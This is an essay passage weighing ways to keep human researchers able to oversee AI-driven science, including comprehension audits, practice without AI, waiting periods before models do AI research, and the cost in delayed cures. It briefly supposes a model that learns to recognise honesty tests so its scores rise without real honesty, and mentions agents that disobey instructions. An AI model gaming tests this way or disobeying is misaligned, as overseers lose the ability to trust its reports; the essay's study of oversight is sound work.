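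Kulveit and colleagues could reply that resistance depends on leverage that AI takes away. The writers' strike hurt the studios because they couldn't get good scripts elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to help governments predict and suppress protests. Differences between countries may not help either, since a country that keeps people in its laboratories will worry about falling behind one that doesn't. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a brief effect.

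These replies are good. They show that resistance has a better chance while employers still need people, as most do now, but they don't show that it must fail. Jedlička's critique does weaken any claim that disempowerment is the default everywhere, and Kulveit and colleagues offer no way to estimate how likely disempowerment is.

The critique is less reassuring about oversight. Jedlička concedes that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before sudden unrest interrupted it. Expertise could disappear during those years, and a revolution couldn't quickly restore it, even if it could shut down a data centre. People are also more likely to protest about wages, jobs and surveillance than about the number of postdocs.

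### What could resist the drift

Competition encourages oversight when a company's mistakes soon hurt its own profits. A chip maker whose AI produces a faulty design will lose money on the first batch, so it has a good reason to keep engineers who can spot the fault. This incentive is weaker when the harm is delayed or falls on somebody else.

Suppose an AI company could check a new training method at a cost of 10. If it doesn't, there is a 1% chance of harm worth 5,000, of which only 200 would fall on the company. Skipping the check saves the company 10 and adds only 2 to its expected losses, but the expected loss to society as a whole is 50. If the company were liable for all the harm, it would pay for the check. This is why Catalini and colleagues want mandatory liability insurance. But insurers would need records of past failures to set a price, and there are none for new and rare kinds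 of harm. A company also can't pay for a disaster that costs more than everything it owns.

Legal requirements can help because they bind every competitor at once. Acemoglu and colleagues mention the minimum years of training required of doctors, which keep them learning even when good advice is available. A similar rule for people who approve AI research would burden each company but put none at a disadvantage to its domestic rivals. Companies abroad could ignore it. Catalini and colleagues suggest that democracies act together and admit to their markets only AI services that meet verifiable safety standards.

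Public money can pay for training that no employer will fund. In the example of the 20 employers, a grant of 60 would be just enough to make the training worthwhile for one employer, and would bring the other 19 benefits worth 95 in total. Governments already subsidise training in aviation, medicine and defence. They also pay for much of the training of scientists at universities, which are under less pressure than companies to replace a student with something cheaper. Premise 4 therefore applies less to academic science than to AI companies, although the companies have the systems that most need oversight. Kulveit and colleagues would add that relying on the state leads to the same problem, because a government that can get its research from AI has less reason to pay for researchers.

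Scientists' own norms are the least expensive protection. Publishers' guidelines bar AI systems from authorship because they can't take responsibility for the work, so a person must be named as the author. Norms like this survive when scientists care what their colleagues think of them, and Asilomar suggests that they can hold even when breaking them would bring an advantage. They are weaker among people competing for their first job, some of whom already see classmates publish more by relying on AI. A hiring committee could ask candidates to explain their results unaided. But if it were the only one to do so, it might have to turn down the candidates with the most publications and lose them to other departments.

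## Ways of keeping people in research, and their costs

Proposals for keeping people in research range from holding oral examinations to not building fully autonomous systems. All of them take time or money, and most could turn into paperwork that doesn't increase people's understanding or influence.

### Examining researchers on their own work

The most detailed proposal is the comprehension audit, which Bodkin and colleagues designed for the leading AI companies in October 2026. It resembles the oral defence of a doctoral thesis. Independent auditors who know the field pick one contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to how the company trains its models. They study its code, results and records before telling the people responsible, who then have too little notice to learn what they should already know. At a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, those people explain what the contribution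 does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer questions.

Nobody has to understand everything, but at least one of the people responsible must understand each important aspect. How well they must understand it varies:

| Understanding required | Aspects of the work |
|---|---|
| Deep | The design, how the software behaves, and why people made the decisions they did |
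| Good familiarity | The main findings and the analysis of results |
| Limited | What happens inside the AI model and the root causes of its behaviour |

If a team fails, the company would have to pause every release that depends on the contribution, including releases to its own staff, until the team could show that it understood the work. After repeated failures, it would also have to withdraw earlier releases. Individuals would not be disciplined, partly because fear of punishment would give staff more reason to cheat.

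The audits address premise 1, that oversight requires people who can judge the work without relying on AI. They also give a company under competitive pressure a reason to keep such people, because a failed audit would delay its next product.

A small number of audits is enough to reveal a widespread problem. If teams would fail an audit on a quarter of their contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, a 99% chance takes 90 audits. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, which is very little for a company that spends billions on computing.

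No company has tried such an audit yet. Regulators already examine pilots and nuclear plant operators, but those exams can draw on well-understood engineering. Bodkin and colleagues also expect staff to check their work more carefully if they might be audited. They cite a study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, but making pilots accountable had no significant effect in that study.

A more serious weakness is that a team can understand its work and still be wrong. Suppose again that a training method seems to make models more honest but only teaches them to recognise honesty tests. The team could explain its code, decisions and results, and pass the audit without knowing why the scores rose. Bodkin and colleagues could hardly demand more, because nobody can yet explain most of what happens inside a large model. But a pass would show only that people know how they built a system, not that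 they know what it will do.

The audits would become a formality if auditors learned to ask easy questions. An auditor who depends on the company for income or access has a reason to ask them, especially when a failed audit would delay a launch. Bodkin and colleagues therefore hope that regulators will eventually make external audits compulsory, and they think the protection is strongest when the company can't choose its auditor.

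### Practising without AI

Mitchell and colleagues want people who oversee AI agents to regularly do the underlying work without AI. This addresses premise 3, that people keep their skills by using them. A researcher who works without AI one day in twenty loses at most 5% of her output, however productive AI makes her on the other days.

Aviation has tried something similar. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allowed. It warned that constant use of automatic systems could make pilots slower to recover an aircraft in trouble. A 2016 study of 126 airline pilots by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann supports the advice. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings, did worse than short-haul pilots when flying a landing approach by hand, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience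 did.

However, the hand-flying skills of the pilots Casner and colleagues studied had declined less than their ability to diagnose failures. That ability may depend on how actively pilots follow what the automation is doing. A laboratory would therefore do better to give its staff an experiment that went wrong and have them find the fault unaided, much as airlines put pilots through engine failures in a simulator. Having staff write code by hand once a month would follow the FAA's advice more literally, but it would preserve a skill that oversight probably doesn't require.

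Unaided work may also do little good without feedback. In the Polish colonoscopy study, the doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without AI after they began using it, but their unaided detection rate fell. If AI caused the fall, regular practice didn't prevent it. But nobody told the doctors which growths they had missed, whereas a researcher who looks for the fault in an old experiment can find out whether she was right.

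Practice is easy to neglect when nobody measures it. The FAA's advice was voluntary, and in 2016 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the agency still had no good way to determine how often pilots flew by hand. Researchers with a deadline would probably save their easiest tasks for the day without AI.

### Nuclear weapons design after testing ended

The United States has spent decades deliberately preserving skill in nuclear weapons design, which people could no longer practise in full. It stopped explosive nuclear tests in September 1992, so for more than thirty years new designers could not see whether their designs worked.

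In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi concluded from interviews with nuclear weapons designers that much of what designers know is judgement they have never written down. Designers acquired it by working beside older colleagues and seeing how tests turned out. If this training stopped for long enough, they argued, nuclear weapons could in a sense become uninvented, and a later generation would have to rediscover much of the knowledge even with all the documents. Part of their evidence was that most countries that built the bomb later took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though they knew it could be done. Britain took about five years, although some of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

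The American government funded substitutes for nuclear tests. Weapons designers now use supercomputer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, and the two main design laboratories review each other's work. Congress later added a programme intended to keep people practising the whole process, from design to production.

Some knowledge was lost anyway. In the 2000s the US government tried to resume making Fogbank, a classified material used in one of its warheads. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the government had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. After long delays, engineers found that the original material had depended on an impurity whose importance its makers had never recognised, so interviewing them could not have revealed it.

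The nuclear weapons laboratories show that a government can keep a small group of experts in practice for decades if it wants to, which is encouraging for AI oversight. But this cost billions of dollars a year, and the laboratories had no commercial rival that could gain by dismissing its own designers. Nobody can be sure how good the younger designers are either, because only a nuclear test could conclusively test their judgement, and they are not allowed to carry one out.

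### Committing to an answer first

A much easier measure is for people to record their own answer before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because people tend to agree with a suggestion they see before forming a view. The measure addresses premise 2, that people check automated work badly.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues had 199 people make decisions with an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, others had to wait for it or ask for it, and the rest saw it immediately with an explanation. Taken together, the first three arrangements made people less likely to follow wrong suggestions. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that chose its tools by user satisfaction would remove this safeguard. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy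 hard thinking.

A biologist could write down the result she expects before an AI agent reports what it found. After a year she would have a record of when she was right, which reviewers seldom get. She would have to choose which results to predict, though, because someone with forty outputs to approve in a morning will write down the first thing that comes to mind.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work. A supervisor who misses them may need a break, a different task or more training. Catching planted errors is harder to fake than measures like time spent reviewing, which people can inflate by leaving a window open. However, supervisors might learn to recognise only the planted errors. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes.

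### Hiring and training by conversation

Academic hiring relies heavily on publications, and AI has made them a poor guide to ability. One early-career mathematician in the survey by Brandenberger and colleagues asked how hiring committees would "know that I'm smart if an AI can replicate my papers".

Etingof and Gerovitch answer that committees should get to know how candidates think. They would base hiring and graduate training more on talks, discussion, oral examinations, mentoring and joint work, and stop treating papers alone as decisive. *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026) similarly assumes that departments will hire mathematicians for what they contribute to human understanding and how well they communicate, including how well they explain mathematics created by AI. According to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers proposes giving more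 credit to people who explain and integrate machine-made results than to those who generate them.

These changes would protect the human role in understanding results and weaken the current incentive for students to publish more by relying on AI. They might also suit AI-made mathematics better than the present system. *The Dialectical Theorem* estimates that absorbing a deep piece of mathematics takes three to five years, and few young researchers will spend that long on somebody else's theorem if only new theorems count.

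Examining every applicant takes a lot of time. If 400 people apply for a post and three professors examine each of them for an hour, one appointment will take 1,200 hours of professors' time. The department is more likely to examine only ten applicants, chosen by their publications. It may therefore reject, without an examination, a student who published less because they avoided AI in order to learn. Departments could share the work by accepting one another's examinations, as doctors' employers accept a common licence.

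Oral examinations also favour people who are fluent and confident. Bodkin and colleagues tell their auditors to allow for anxiety, disability and language, and hiring committees would need to do the same. Coaching by AI is less of a problem in hiring than in an audit, because an auditor needs to know whether a team already understood its work when the team approved it. A job candidate who learned a theorem from AI only last week still understands it if they can answer every follow-up question.

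Committees could use long conversations to assess researchers' own abilities, since a paper may now reflect only the abilities of the AI model. Nobody has shown that this would help committees choose better researchers, let alone better overseers of AI.

### Making authors answer for their agents

Publishers already require a human author. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, argue that anyone who accepts authorship must oversee the agents, disclose what the agents did, and answer for the research after publication. They compare an agent to a graduate student, who will make mistakes and need criticism. Under the guidelines in *AI and authorship*, authors should disclose the tool's name, version and provider, when they used it and for which tasks, and they must check every citation, statistic and conclusion it produced.

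An agent may do so much of the work that no person has contributed enough to be an author. Resnik and colleagues would not list the agent instead. They want people to contribute more from the beginning, at the points where the project could still change direction. If it is too late for that, someone could audit the data, propose another interpretation or repeat an experiment.

These late additions could be valuable or just busywork. Most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. If a mathematician adds two paragraphs of interpretation to one of them so that it has an eligible author, nobody gains any agency over the theorem. The rule would do more good if it required the mathematician to understand the proof, but people might then wait months to use a result that Lean had already checked.

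Resnik and colleagues go furthest on misconduct. They would count it as reckless to do research with AI and not review the output. Under US federal rules, recklessness can amount to research misconduct even without intent to deceive, so a scientist could be answerable for data that an agent invented. They admit that this would be new in law, and that institutions would need guidance on how to tell negligence from recklessness. The rule would give a scientist's signature some force, but only in cases that somebody investigates, so a scientist who skimmed a hundred papers that happened to be sound would face no consequences.

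They answer critics who call so much oversight inefficient by saying that speed should not come at the expense of rigour and accountability, and that agents still make mistakes and disobey instructions. They also say close oversight is warranted "at this very early stage", an argument that will weaken if agents become more reliable than the people who check them.

### Waiting before a new model does AI research

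AI companies use each new model to help build the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a new leading model before using it for its own AI research. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait after training such a model, during which it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

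A waiting period slows the growth in work that needs oversight and gives people time to catch up, though it doesn't teach anyone a skill. If a law required it, every company in the country would be delayed at once, which addresses premise 4.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A 60-day wait for each new model delayed it by about four months in total, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model during the wait, and it is only slightly worse. These figures depend on a speculative model of how AI speeds up its own development, but such short waits seem unlikely to yield the "extra year or two" that Amodei had earlier said would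 greatly reduce the risk.

Critics who fear losing control of AI think this is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and the critical level of ability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an agreement with China.

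How useful a short wait is depends on what people do during it. As worded, Anthropic's commitment doesn't require anyone to study the new model or the research behind it, so staff could spend the two weeks preparing experiments to run on day 15. The company also decides which research counts as improving capabilities.

Comprehension audits would be a good use of the waiting period. Bodkin and colleagues expect two auditors to complete about two audits a week, so they could do four in 14 days and 17 in 60. If teams would fail on a quarter of their contributions, four audits would have a 68% chance of finding at least one failure, and 17 would have a 99% chance. A 60-day wait would be long enough to find out whether a company's researchers no longer understood much of their work, but a 14-day wait might not be.

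### Leaving autonomous systems unbuilt

Some scientists would rather not have fully autonomous research systems. In December 2025 Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, published a blog post called *Please, don't automate science!* He didn't mind AI as a tool, but he objected to systems designed to replace people at every stage, mainly because research gives many people's lives meaning. Asked whether he would put the joy of research ahead of a cure for cancer, he replied that human scientists would cure cancer eventually.

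Hosseini (2026), in *Does science need autonomous AI?*, responds to three arguments for using autonomous AI in science. The first is that it will improve health. Hosseini replies that research does so only if it follows human values, which people dispute and can't easily turn into instructions for a machine. The second is that it will save money. He replies that the estimates often omit the cost of developing the systems, supervising them and correcting their errors. The third is that it is needed to deal with climate change, which he doubts because people already know enough to act. Hosseini wants "AI in the loop", with people doing the research and AI checking it.

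That arrangement would protect skill better than any other measure, because people would keep every role and so keep practising. They also wouldn't have to watch a machine for rare mistakes. AI is also good at finding errors in human work, as Masullo's long proof showed.

Hosseini's replies are weaker on the benefits of autonomy. Knowing that emissions must fall doesn't produce a cheaper battery, but an autonomous laboratory might find one. Disputes about values matter little for many medical goals, since hardly anyone objects to curing childhood leukaemia. Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, share the worry that people's abilities will decline, but conclude that science should "embrace this shift rather than resist it". They would change institutions to reward understanding over the number of papers, and to require audit trails and human approval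 where agents run physical experiments. Some of them built Denario, a system of research agents, so they have a stake in this conclusion.

It is also late to decide against building these systems. Bodkin and colleagues point to an open-source project that already runs a research loop with nobody reviewing the intermediate steps. A ban would have to define "fully autonomous", and a company could escape most definitions by paying someone to approve the work without checking it. Hosseini seems to have accepted that the systems will be used, since he co-wrote the paper on authors' duties four months later.

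### The cost to patients

The case against keeping people in research is that it may delay cures, and people may die as a result. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year. If ending it depended on superintelligent AI, about 200,000 more people would die during the four-month delay that Gould and Bostock estimate. Many more could die if the delay lasted until Togelius's "eventually".

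People can also make results worse when they have the final say. In the diagnostic trial that Sánchez describes, physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 76%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The gap was wider for a newer system, MAI-DxO, in a study that Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026. The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and the physicians 36%, even though the physicians could use reference materials.

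Sánchez cites an estimate that diagnostic mistakes kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people a year in the United States. A patient with a rare disease has no reason to accept a worse diagnosis so that her doctor can stay in practice. Similarly, if an AI agent chooses experiments better than a scientist does, a funder who insists on the scientist's choice will get fewer discoveries for the same money.

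This argument is strong, and the obvious replies only partly answer it. Simulated cases leave out much of a doctor's job, such as noticing that a patient is frightened or hiding something. The journal's cases are also unusually hard, and generalists would refer many of them to a specialist. But Microsoft's system still led by 80% to 47% on more typical emergency cases. In the GPT-4 trial, involving physicians did no harm compared with ordinary practice, but it lost most of the improvement the model could have made.

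People can stay skilled without making the final decision. Audits, practice and changes to hiring don't require anyone to overrule a better AI system. For example, a doctor could record her own diagnosis before the hospital acts on the AI's.

Having the doctor order another test whenever she disagrees with the system would be expensive when the accuracy gap is as large as Microsoft's. Suppose the system is right in 83% of cases and the doctor in 36%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Only the system will be right in 53% of cases, and only the doctor in 6%, so when exactly one of them is right, it will be the doctor about one time in ten. Extra tests would make sense when a mistake would be fatal or the test is cheap, but not in every disagreement.

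How much checking delays research also depends on what else the research is waiting for. A drug may spend ten years in development, most of it in laboratory work and trials. If a team spends two weeks checking an agent's analysis while recruiting patients, the drug arrives no later. Even if all other work stops for those two weeks, development takes only about 0.4% longer. An unchecked mistake, however, could send a useless drug into a trial that takes years.

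Defenders of waiting periods can weigh the 200,000 lives lost to the delay against the danger of losing control of AI. If losing control would kill everyone, the wait would only need to reduce that risk by about one chance in 40,000 to save as many lives on average as were lost. But almost any delay passes this test, and nobody can measure a change in risk that small. A convincing defence would have to show what people will learn during the wait.

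### Where the cost is lowest

Keeping people involved causes the least delay in pure mathematics. The proof assistant Lean can verify a proof on the day it appears, so anyone who needs the theorem can use it at once, even if mathematicians take five years to understand it. The exceptions are results with immediate consequences, such as a faster way to break a code.

Having scientists work out what they expect to find, and why, also causes little delay in fields where physical work sets the pace. An ecologist who has to wait until spring for her next measurements can do this in January without delaying her work. Astronomers who wait months for telescope time are in a similar position. The practice will slow research more if robots and better-chosen experiments shorten these waits.

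AI research moves much faster, so a pause there holds up more work and may delay everything that better models would make possible. But audits take so few hours that they would barely slow a company down, and a mistake in a training method can spread to every later model. Examining people and having them practise therefore probably gives the most protection for the money in AI research, even though human involvement is cheaper elsewhere.

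The drawbacks of keeping people in research are greatest when someone is waiting for the answer, as in an emergency ward or an epidemic. In those settings, it is best to keep people's training separate from urgent decisions. A hospital could use the AI's diagnosis for today's patients and train its young doctors without AI on last year's cases, whose outcomes are already known.
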